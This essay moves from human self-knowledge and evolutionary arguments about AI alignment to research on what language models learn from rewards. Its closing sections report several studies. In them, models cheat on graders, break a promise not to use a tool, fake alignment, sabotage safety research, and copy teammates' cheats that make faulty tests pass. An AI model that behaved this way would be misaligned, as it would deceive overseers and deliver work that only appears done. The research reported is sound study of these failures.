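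If people knew their implicit motives, their questionnaire scores and story scores should agree. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 49 papers covering 6,151 people and found an average correlation of 0.13 between the two. Questionnaire scores therefore account for less than 2% of the variation in story scores. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power, and the last was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier analysis of achievement alone had found a correlation of 0.09. The correlation was no higher in older samples, so people don't seem to learn about their implicit motives as they age.

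People also seem to choose goals that fit their explicit motives. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* found that the personal goals of 309 people in the United States and Germany correlated with the motives they claimed but had little relation to the motives expressed in their stories. A lawyer who describes herself as competitive might therefore spend years pursuing a partnership and enjoy the competition less than she expected.

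The low correlation is evidence that people don't know their own motives only if the stories measure motives. Story scores are noisy, which weakens any correlation, though the noise would have to be extreme to reduce a strong correlation to 0.13. A more serious possibility is that the two methods measure different things, as David McClelland, who pioneered this research, believed. He argued that psychologists shouldn't use one name for two measures that don't correlate. An implicit motive also isn't necessarily an inborn reward, since a person could learn to enjoy competition and not realise it.

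### Wanting and liking

People may not be able to identify their rewards by noticing what they enjoy. Kent Berridge concluded from experiments on rodents that *wanting* something and *liking* it depend on partly separate brain systems. He and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in some rats' brains, after which the rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding. Yet when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as before. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels worked harder for sweet food but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

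The two can also separate in people. In 1991, Richard Lamb and colleagues let a few men with a history of heroin use press a lever for injections. The men soon stopped pressing for a placebo but kept pressing for a low dose of morphine, even though they rated the effects of the two no differently. In 2005, Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger showed people happy or angry faces too briefly to notice. Thirsty people then poured and drank more of a sweet drink after happy faces than after angry ones, but didn't report feeling any better.

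Someone who craves a thing without liking it usually knows that she wants it, but she is more likely to be wrong about whether she will enjoy it and why she keeps pursuing it. Wanting without liking also makes it harder to list human rewards by introspection. Butlin regards the relationship between pleasure and reward as uncertain. If the brain can learn from a signal that a person doesn't feel as pleasure, a list of her pleasures could leave out some of her rewards.

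### Ignorance as an adaptation

In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that some of people's ignorance of their own motives is useful, rather than a limitation of the brain. Deception is common in nature. *Self-Deception*, a chapter of Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson's 2018 book *The Elephant in the Brain*, begins with the harmless red milksnake, whose stripes resemble those of a deadly coral snake. When animals often deceive each other, they benefit from detecting deception. A person who knows she is lying may look nervous and give herself away, so believing the lie can help her deceive others.

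William von Hippel and Trivers developed the argument in 2011. They added that the mental effort of lying can give a liar away, and that people punish honest mistakes less severely than lies. Simler and Hanson apply similar reasoning to many human motives. For example, a man who gives to charity to be admired will seem more generous if he believes he is doing it for the poor.

Self-deception doesn't require a person to know the truth and hide it from himself. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that it seems paradoxical only because people model it on one person deliberately deceiving another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) defines it minimally as holding a false belief, despite evidence against it, because of a motivation or emotion. A woman who has never wondered why she laughs doesn't know the reason, but she isn't deceiving herself.

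In 2019, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele reported two experiments with 688 people in total. After a difficult test, they told half the participants that they could earn money by convincing others in a short conversation that they had done well. Before the conversation, this half privately rated their own performance more highly than the other half did. The researchers also gave people partly random feedback, and those whose confidence it happened to raise became more persuasive. This is good evidence for both steps of Trivers's argument, that people come to believe what they need others to believe, and that believing it helps them convince others.

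One weakness of the argument is its assumption that lies are easy to spot. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies with more than 24,000 participants, who correctly distinguished lies from truths only 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. If people can barely tell lies from truths, liars gain little by deceiving themselves. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these studies mostly involve strangers telling trivial lies, whereas our ancestors lied to people who knew them well and could question them. Another weakness is that the experiments on confidence concern beliefs about ability, so they don't show that people hide their motives from themselves.

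### Byrnes's objection

Simler and Hanson think that people's ignorance about laughter needs a special explanation. They point out that flinching is involuntary too, but everyone understands that it protects us from being hit. Byrnes objected in 2026 that no special explanation is necessary, because people start out ignorant of everything and the purpose of laughter is much harder to work out than that of flinching.

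Byrnes also doubts that genes could produce such specific ignorance. A programmer couldn't edit the code for an untrained image classifier so that, after learning from pictures the programmer doesn't control, it would be confused only about the tyres of one Toyota model, because the code contains nothing about tyres. He thinks the same is true of genes and the cortex. If genes can't pick out a person's concept of status to make it rewarding, they can't pick it out to confuse her about it either, and the same goes for her ideas about laughter.

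If he is right, we should take people's accounts of themselves a little more seriously. When a woman says she isn't trying to impress anyone and so isn't seeking status, a follower of Trivers can reply that she evolved to be unaware of that motive. Without that reply, her statement is some evidence against the status explanation, though she may not know which reward is responsible for her behavior.

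The objection is weaker against a general tendency to believe whatever makes a good impression. Byrnes accepts that people reason in self-serving ways, and his Approval Reward could explain why. If a woman's friends despise social climbers, she dislikes thinking of herself as one, so she looks for another reason for accepting the invitation. This doesn't require any genes specific to social climbing. Selection might have strengthened the tendency because it made people more persuasive, or the tendency might be a side effect of wanting approval.

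### Telling the explanations apart

People don't know why they yawn, although nobody would think less of them for knowing, so people are clearly sometimes just ignorant of why they do things. Such ignorance should be greatest where the explanation is hardest to work out, whereas strategic self-deception should be greatest where the truth is embarrassing. Self-deception should also affect people's views of themselves more than their views of others.

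The evidence on that last point is mixed. Bibb Latané and John Darley found in the 1960s that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present, and Nisbett and Wilson report that participants always denied that this had influenced them. But people who only heard about the experiments also predicted that bystanders would make no difference, to themselves or to anyone else, so the denials look like plain ignorance. On the other hand, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported in 2000 that 83% of a group of students expected to buy a daffodil for charity but thought only 56% of their peers would, and 43% actually did. The students greatly overestimated their own generosity but were fairly realistic about others, as Trivers would predict, although they may have relied on their good intentions and ignored how often such intentions fail.

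The near-zero correlation for power also seems to fit Trivers's theory, since power is the least respectable of the three motives. But the difference from the other two correlations is small, and people may be hiding the motive from researchers rather than from themselves. Köllner and Schultheiss suggest that people may deny wanting power on questionnaires because it looks bad.

Comparing cultures could help show whether genes make people confused about particular motives, such as status-seeking. If they do, people should be confused about their own status-seeking even where open ambition is respectable. If the confusion comes from learned disapproval, it should be weaker in those cultures.

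Schwardmann and van der Weele's method could test whether preparing to persuade others changes what people believe about their own generosity. Researchers could offer some people money for convincing an interviewer that they are generous, then ask everyone to predict privately how much they would give to a stranger if nobody could find out. Comparing the predictions with what people gave would show who was mistaken. If people are simply ignorant of their own motives, there is no reason to expect the offer to change their predictions. If Trivers is right, those preparing to persuade the interviewer should overestimate their own generosity more than the others.

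## Whether human evolution shows that AI alignment is hard

Anyone who has studied biology knows what natural selection favours, but hardly anyone responds by trying to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. Some AI researchers see this as a warning about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection shaped human minds by favouring whatever increased inclusive fitness.
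2. The minds it produced want other things, such as tasty food, sex and friendship.
3. Pursuing those things used to lead to descendants, but new conditions, such as modern contraception, exposed the gap.
4. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the ways that matter.
5. A trained AI system may therefore want something other than what its designers trained it for, and this may only become obvious in new conditions.

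The best-known defenders of the argument are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think we will almost certainly fail to give AI systems motives that stay compatible with human well-being outside training.

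### Squirrels and condoms

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain the first half of the argument. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters before any of them could work out that storing food would help them leave descendants, so selection favoured a simple urge to hide nuts rather than a desire for descendants and the ability to plan for winter. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the human taste for sweetness in the same way.

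Engineers usually train AI systems by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the numbers inside a system so that its outputs score better. Yudkowsky and Soares think this process also tends to find whatever mechanism improves the score most easily. Systems with different goals may earn the same score. For example, if users approve of a chatbot's answers only when they help, a chatbot whose goal is to help and one whose goal is to win approval will do equally well in training.

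Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), adds a reason to expect trouble as systems become more capable. Our ape ancestors couldn't eat for the sake of their reproductive fitness because they couldn't reason about it. Their descendants could, but they still ate and had sex because they enjoyed it, and they invented condoms to prevent pregnancy. Soares expects AI systems to go through a similar "sharp left turn", in which their abilities suddenly extend far beyond what they were trained on but their good behaviour does not.

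He expects abilities to carry over better than goals because experience corrects mistaken beliefs. A hunter who is wrong about where deer drink will go hungry until she changes her mind. Nothing similar corrects a goal. A couple who use contraception because they don't want children aren't mistaken about how the world works.

This argument assumes only that training scores behaviour, that different goals can produce the same behaviour during training, and that those goals can lead to different behaviour when new options appear. It doesn't require brains and artificial neural networks to work alike. The possibility is hard to deny. The dispute is mostly about how far a system's goals are likely to depart from the intended ones, and whether human evolution is good evidence about that.

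Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* paraphrases *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as claiming that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other environments from how it was selected or trained. Human evolution doesn't fit such a strong claim very well. Someone who knew only what our ancestors needed could have guessed that people today would want food, sex and company, though probably not that they would invent sucralose.

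Sucralose is one of the book's main examples of the gap between what people want and what increases their fitness. But *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that in a society with too much food, eating a lot of sugar leads to obesity, which harms health and fertility, so replacing sugar with sucralose may increase people's fitness. Contraception is a better example because it directly prevents births.

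### Whether selection had a target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, objected in 2023 that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't a separate target of selection. In his example, a breeder keeps mostly the moths that look pale. Each copy of the gene variant for paleness leaves an average of 45 copies in the next generation, compared with 32.5 for the dark variant. The pale variant is fitter, but the breeder was selecting for paleness and didn't need to know about fitness.

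The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Dark peppered moths became common in English industrial areas when soot darkened the surfaces they rested on, and pale ones recovered when the air became cleaner. Sotala concludes that we should ask whether people still want the particular things that selection favoured, such as sex and the survival of their children. They mostly do. He thinks AI systems might do even better, since engineers can keep the training target fixed.

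However, if the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark variant would have been fitter. In the wild, birds ate the moths they could see, so whichever colour helped moths survive and reproduce became more common, even as that colour changed. Dynomight similarly accepts that selection favours the things people want only insofar as they help people reproduce, and points out that if someone is wonderful at making attractive people laugh but never reproduces, the genes that helped won't spread.

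Sotala's distinction is still useful for thinking about AI. An engineer who trains a program to recognise pictures of cats is like the breeder, because she can score what she wants directly. An engineer who wants a program to improve people's lives can usually score only something that tends to go with that, such as users' ratings. The argument from evolution is more worrying for her, since her program is more like the wild moths, whose colour spread because it usually helped them survive.

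### Judging by population

Cannell, who explained status by empowerment, thinks we should judge the evolution of human intelligence by its results. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured roughly by how many copies of their genes exist. The fear about AI is that it will leave nothing its makers value. Human intelligence could have had a similar result for human genes if it had led people to stop reproducing, but it didn't. Cannell adds that if intelligent species often died out this way, we might expect to find their ruins.

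The missing ruins are weak evidence, because we would also find none if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build anything. That leaves only the success of our own species as evidence, and as Cannell acknowledges, we wouldn't be here to discuss the matter if we had died out in this way.

Critics also reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations, and that this can be bad for the species. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10% more children than non-carriers, but everyone has 20% fewer children once the whole species carries it. The gene will spread to everyone, and they will then have 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many children as their ancestors did. Cannell answers that populations compete too, and that a gene this harmful creates selection for ways of suppressing it. His critics accept that this happens but think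 most selection takes place within populations.

Katja Grace takes an even broader view in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), arguing that natural selection in its widest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and that humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time, perhaps by spreading to other galaxies. One reply is that survival helps with almost any goal, so a capable species might be good at surviving regardless of what its members wanted.

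That reply also shows why a large population should do little to reassure an engineer. An AI system that copied itself onto every computer in the world would be a great success by Cannell's measure, even if it no longer did anything its designers wanted. Cannell's argument is good evidence that a gap between fitness and what people want need not end in extinction, but it doesn't show that the gap is small.

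### Sperm banks and birth rates

Sperm donation is a better test of what people want, because it can produce many descendants with very little effort or expense. Dynomight mentions a Dutch man who has donated so often that he may have 1,000 biological children. If men mainly wanted to spread their genes, they would compete to do the same. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a 2025 review of this debate, Byrnes suggests that they would bid their life savings for the opportunity. But sperm banks have to pay donors, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *A lot of people want kids*. They add that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

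Selection built rewards that worked with the options our ancestors had, and when sperm banks offered a far more effective way to reproduce, few people cared. Sperm banks may be too recent for selection to have produced men who long to visit them, and Dynomight thinks that any genes that encouraged donating would now be under enormous selection to spread. This could explain why there is a gap between what people want and what would spread their genes, but it doesn't remove the gap.

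Falling birth rates are harder to interpret. Byrnes notes that most countries are well below the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep a population stable. This could mean that contraception lets people satisfy their desires without increasing their fitness. But Cannell points out that condom-like devices are at least 5,000 years old, and Sotala argues that people have always had ways of limiting their families. Anthropologists report that the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Sex has therefore never been enough to produce surviving offspring, because adults also had to want to keep and raise a baby.

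Sotala adds that foragers tended to want fewer children than farmers did, because foragers had to carry young children from camp to camp, while farmers could put theirs to work. Modern children are expensive and do little work, so people who have few may be responding to their circumstances much as their ancestors did. This could explain why birth rates fell, but it doesn't mean that modern parents are maximising their fitness, since, as Symons noted, most choose to have far fewer children than they could.

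Still, most people want children. In 2022, Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal reported that about 22% of adults surveyed in Michigan neither had children nor wanted any. The other 78% had children, wanted them or were undecided. Some people go through years of fertility treatment to have a child.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a thought experiment about a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The treatment prevents every disease and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would eventually choose it, although the child would no longer carry their genes. If so, people want children and don't much care about genes. Having children has so far meant passing on genes because nobody has been able to separate the two.

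Byrnes doubts that there is a right answer to whether such parents would be failing by evolution's standard. Every gene that selection has favoured in animals was made of DNA, so the evolutionary record fits both "spread your DNA" and "spread whatever carries your inherited traits". An AI system's training record could be ambiguous in the same way, but its designers would care which interpretation it adopted.

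### Seven invented scores

Dynomight divides the problem into two questions: how well evolution broke fitness down into simpler subgoals, and how well people still pursue those subgoals. To answer the second, Dynomight scores how strongly modern people pursue each of the seven motives on Kenrick and colleagues' list, with a 10 meaning as strongly as our ancestors did.

| Subgoal | Score | Dynomight's reasoning |
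|---|---|---|
| Bodily needs | 9.5 | People still avoid hunger and cold, but many eat badly |
| Self-protection | 9 | People still avoid violence and drowning, but neglect risks such as traffic |
| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could make more friends, but have substitutes such as television |
| Status | 10 | People seem as interested as ever |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Substitutes and other activities compete for attention |
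| Keeping a mate | 8 | Divorce has declined since the 1980s, but ancestral habits are uncertain |
| Parenting | 7 | Some people go to great lengths to have children, but birth rates are falling |

The average score is 8.2, but Dynomight says the scores are invented, so the average reflects one writer's impressions. Tyre's argument about status inspired the essay, and status gets the only perfect score.

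The choice of subgoals matters more than the exact scores. Dynomight admits that one could "prove" people are perfectly aligned by choosing a subgoal such as watching short videos, and tries to avoid this by using only subgoals that mattered for reproduction in the past. That helps, but Kenrick and colleagues were trying to describe the motives people have now. Their list would probably omit any motive that our ancestors had and we have lost, so the scores were likely to come out high.

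Dynomight sees two ways to interpret the result. One is that evolution failed at the first step, because someone could score 10 on all seven subgoals and never think of donating sperm. The other is that it succeeded surprisingly well, because people still plan to have babies even though birth control lets them avoid it. Dynomight gives much of the credit for this to culture, since parents who value children tend to raise children who value them too. This is not encouraging for AI, because if AI systems developed a culture of their own, the ideas that spread best in it might be ones that encouraged the systems to copy themselves, whatever their designers had trained them to do.

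### Two places where a gap can open

Contraception and sperm banks show a gap between fitness and reward. The brain rewards sex and perhaps the care of children, but no reward depends on how many copies of a person's genes reach the next generation. There can also be a gap between reward and learned values, because people don't always want what their brains would reward.

Byrnes gives the example of a woman who has never tried cocaine but knows that it would be intensely rewarding. She turns it down, although a simple theory on which people want whatever brings the most reward predicts that she will want some now. Her learned values come from rewards she has already had, and cocaine hasn't given her any. She knows about it from stories of addicts, so she might estimate its value at −5 even if the first dose would bring a reward of 50. Because she refuses, she never experiences the prediction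 error that would raise her estimate.

She may also foresee that the drug would change what she wants. Right now she wants to look after her daughter, and she judges becoming an addict by whether she could still do that.

A perfect reward maximiser might also refuse cocaine, if addiction would bring her less reward in the long run. A drug with no harmful effects would be a stricter test. One reader of Dynomight's essay suggests that people readily accept a pill that allows sex without children, but would be horrified by one that supplied the emotions of parenthood without a child. If that is right, parents want the child itself, even though their brains may have learned to want it through rewarding feelings.

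The gap between reward and learned values may not last. If the woman took cocaine a few times, the reward would change her estimate, and she might come to want it more than anything else. Byrnes thinks something similar happens to whole cultures. Most individuals don't set out to trigger their inborn rewards as directly as possible, but over generations people have invented ice cream, video games, fentanyl and virtual friends.

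For an engineer, this gap between a system's values and its reward can be good or bad. Suppose a programming task accidentally rewards cheating, as training tasks for AI models sometimes do. A system that had come to value writing good programs, and so never tried cheating, would be better than one that wanted reward. But if the engineer had rewarded exactly the right thing, she would want the system's values to stay close to the reward.

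### Pope's comparison

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks that only the relationship between reward and learned values tells us much about AI. Gradient descent adjusts an AI system directly, whereas natural selection changes only the genes that build brains, and each brain then learns for decades. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in 20 years, all within a single step of selection. Because so much learning happens outside selection's control, he finds it unsurprising that people's values have little to do with fitness. He thinks no sensible developer would train an AI system this way.

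Pope also argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of similar brains, so we should expect them to turn out differently. Someone who loves ice cream, for example, usually grew up with it. He therefore denies that modern people are an example of minds that trained in one environment and then misbehaved in another.

This is convincing for ice cream but less so for the contraceptive pill. Women who were already adults when the pill went on sale in 1960 had formed their values without it, and many soon started taking it. But few had wanted as many births as possible, and the pill let them act on wants they already had. It exposed an existing gap between fitness and reward, but it didn't show that their learned values had failed to carry over.

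Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because its owners use landmines as hubcaps. He argues that other car makers have nothing to learn from this company, since they know why its cars explode and don't use landmines. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this reasoning would rule out almost any argument from past cases, because the mechanism is never exactly the same. Pope replied that he was rejecting two particular uses of evolution, as evidence that AI will undergo a sharp left turn and as a guide to other aspects of AI development.

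Pope is right that the size of the human gap is weak evidence about AI if the gap depends on a process that engineers don't use. But the more modest conclusion, that a system may learn a different goal from the intended one, doesn't depend on evolution, because the robot from the mazes with green exits also supports it. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* objects that engineers constantly train systems for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. That is true, but it is mostly evidence about situations similar to training, and Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about situations that differ from it.

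### A designer who went away

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training, but draws a less reassuring lesson. Answering CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, he says that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its reward function. He places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Tooby and Cosmides, who give learning during life a smaller role. The dispute about AI therefore depends partly on how the brain works. Selection shapes desires much as gradient descent shapes a model if genes specify many of our desires fairly directly, but it is more like an engineer writing a reward function if genes mostly supply rewards.

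To clarify the second comparison, Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago and intended them to have high inclusive fitness. She gave them a powerful ability to learn and sensible inborn rewards, tested them in Africa, and went away. When she returns today, she finds people who consult horoscopes, explore imaginary worlds from their sofas, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev chose every reward herself, so she can't blame a blind process like natural selection. She is surprised because humans kept inventing options that didn't exist when she tested them. Byrnes expects the designers of future AI systems to be surprised in the same way if those systems can make discoveries on their own.

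Unlike Ev, engineers can stay and supervise a system as it learns. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* reconciles Pope and Byrnes by suggesting that the danger depends on how closely they do so. In 2022, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, made a related point by comparing training to animal breeding. He thought humans bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the range of situations people face today. If the friendliest and cleverest of them kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might work until their descendants were far more capable than we are.

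Byrnes takes supervision seriously but doubts that testing a system before its release could make anyone very confident in it, because the tests can't cover ideas the system hasn't had yet. Supervisors may also have trouble telling why a system behaves well. *Scheming AIs* (2023) imagines that technology stops advancing and natural selection continues for a vastly longer time among people who understand it. Some of those who thrived might value their genes for their own sake, and others might simply want as many children as possible. A third group might have different ambitions and pursue fitness only to gain the power to achieve them later. All three groups would have large families, so counting their descendants wouldn't distinguish them.

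## What current AI models learn from their rewards

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their developers can't infer a model's motives from its scores, just as they couldn't infer those families' motives from the number of their children. But researchers can save copies of a model at different points in its training, change what the copies believe and compare how they behave, which nobody can do with people.

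### How developers reward a language model

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. If the task is to write a program, the grader usually runs a set of tests. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 in a large and varied set of simulated workspaces.

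Tests can't measure whether an answer is honest, so developers also have a second model grade answers against written principles. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. They wrote a "constitution" of five rules, which included avoiding harm, being honest, and preferring six cheeses common in America to six European ones. They trained the model on documents and examples illustrating the rules, then had one of Anthropic's Claude models score how well gpt-oss-20b's answers followed them.

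To turn scores into learning, they used a common method in which the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt *i* gets an *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its score, r̄ is the average score of the group and s is the standard deviation. If one attempt out of four passes the tests, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes the words of the successful attempt more likely and the words of the others less likely. If all four attempts pass, none is better than average and the model learns nothing, just as a slice of cake that is exactly as good as expected produces no prediction error.

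| | Evolved human rewards | Rewards for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the reward | Natural selection | Developers, through tests and written principles |
| After training | Rewards continue throughout life | Rewards normally stop when the developer fixes the weights |
| Revision | Over many generations | Between versions, often within months |
| Human concepts | The learner has to acquire them while rewards are already acting | Pretraining supplies many of them before the rewards begin |

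The last row matters most for the symbol grounding problem. Genes can't specify a concept of honesty to reward, but developers can write the word "honest" and rely on a grader that has also learned from human writing. After training, Khursheed and colleagues' models almost always chose the listed cheeses, which the original model rarely did. An inborn human preference for American cheese would have been very hard to evolve. But the grader scores only the answer, so a model that merely sounds honest can earn the same reward as an honest one.

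A released model's weights normally stay the same whether its attempts succeed or fail (second row), so researchers can't run the useful test of stopping its rewards and seeing which of its values fade, as they could in principle with a person.

Frequent revision gives developers a chance to correct mistakes that selection would take many generations to remove. OpenAI intends its written specification to apply up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution for Claude to change in important ways. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that today's choices may last longer than these plans suggest, because current behaviour could carry over into later, more powerful models.

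Engineers' rewards also share a weakness with evolved ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, a developer who wants working software rewards passing tests. Evolution similarly made food rewarding because eating helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

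### Whether a model wants reward

Suppose one of those tests contains a mistake, so correct code fails it. A model whose goal is reward will write incorrect code that passes. One whose goal is working software will report the mistake. A model that has learned only habits will do whatever it did in similar situations, perhaps changing the code until the error messages stop. All three could have scored the same in training if the tests there were correct.

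Turner (2022) makes the best-known argument against the first possibility in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Such an agent would, for example, take the reward for eating pizza without eating any. Turner argues that training doesn't generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought in the network led to it, and those patterns need not be about reward. For example, sweetness shaped what the woman in the bakery wants, but she wants cake rather than sweetness itself.

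Turner later specified that he meant methods that directly strengthen successful behaviour, without the agent using a model of the world to plan ahead. Critics reply that this leaves out people, who plan, and that language models can reason about their situation too. They also point out that language models often cheat. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code and forbade it to output code from memory. The model repeatedly output code from memory anyway and reached correct answers.

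Irregular called this a form of reward hacking. But the behavior doesn't show that GLM-5.3 wanted reward, because a model that wanted to find the flaws, or one that habitually used whatever it remembered, might have done the same. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change what a model believes will be rewarded.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to do this. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader favours one behaviour and its leadership favours the opposite. A second copy learned from documents with the two preferences swapped. If R is how often a copy chooses a certain behaviour, the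 size of the effect is

Δ = logit R(grader favours it) − logit R(leadership favours it)

where logit R means ln(R / (1 − R)). Setting the two parties against each other is essential. A model that learned only that graders prefer double quotation marks might use them because it assumed users liked them as well.

The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In most cases, it correctly identified whom the model was trained to please, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

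They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 from a stretch of training that rewarded ability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. A copy from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%, so Δ rose from about 0.7 to 4.2.

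The documents gave the copies information about what graders reward, but no reward for breaking promises. A woman who has never tried cocaine doesn't start to want it when she learns how rewarding it is. The late copy did act on what it had learned from the documents, so in this respect it was closer to a reward maximiser than she is. In another example, which fits Turner's definition almost exactly, a late copy was asked for an odd number but gave an even one because an attached note described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, but the experiment with promises was systematic.

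I would be a mistake to conclude that all language models want reward.

The o3 copies sided with the grader more as training went on, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, but the increase was small or uncertain on some sets. The method also can't show whether a model values a grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal.

Later training can also change how a model reasons and behaves. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that written reasoning about grading and oversight increased during the same stretch of o3's training. In a task that tempts the model to falsify records, such reasoning appeared in 54.9% of attempts at the end of that stretch and 2.7% after later training, in the released model. Falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, the reasoning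 fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the released model had better motives in the first task or had just stopped writing such thoughts down.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. They trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks whose graders were easy to fool, and gave it hints about how to fool them. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned, although the training had rewarded none of this. The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it didn't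 develop the wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran, or by returning the exact answers needed to pass them. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time by the end of training. The researchers measured misalignment in ten ways. In one scenario, the model could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as cheating became more common, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that never cheated.

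Other results are less consistent. A separate replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from giving permission. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of Anthropic's tests on o3 and found no misaligned behaviour, but o3 had rarely cheated successfully in that part of its training, so it had little chance to learn the same lesson.

If permission makes the difference, the reward alone can't explain what the models learned, because it favoured the same cheating in both cases. Jose and Stastny think models already associate cheating with misalignment. Human writing is an obvious source of that association, since people who cheat in stories and news reports often do other bad things. The simulated birds that learned to look for worms had no ideas about what kind of bird eats worms. A child who takes a biscuit with permission learns something different from one who steals it,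 and a language model may be more like the child than the birds in this way.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating in agents without training them. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was wrong. He told the agents not to write code to suit the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. He counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

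When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, with labels showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents seem to cheat partly because of what they believe about the grader. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do so. Of 68 agents that had an empty team file and weren't told this, 4 cheated. But beliefs about the grader don't explain why agents copied cheats that had failed. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that a teammate's code also shows an agent a way to cheat that it may not have thought of itself.

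As in Asch's experiments, a single dissenter could make a large difference. When a teammate's cheat carried no label, 54 of 84 agents cheated, and a warning from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced this to 18. But when the check had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

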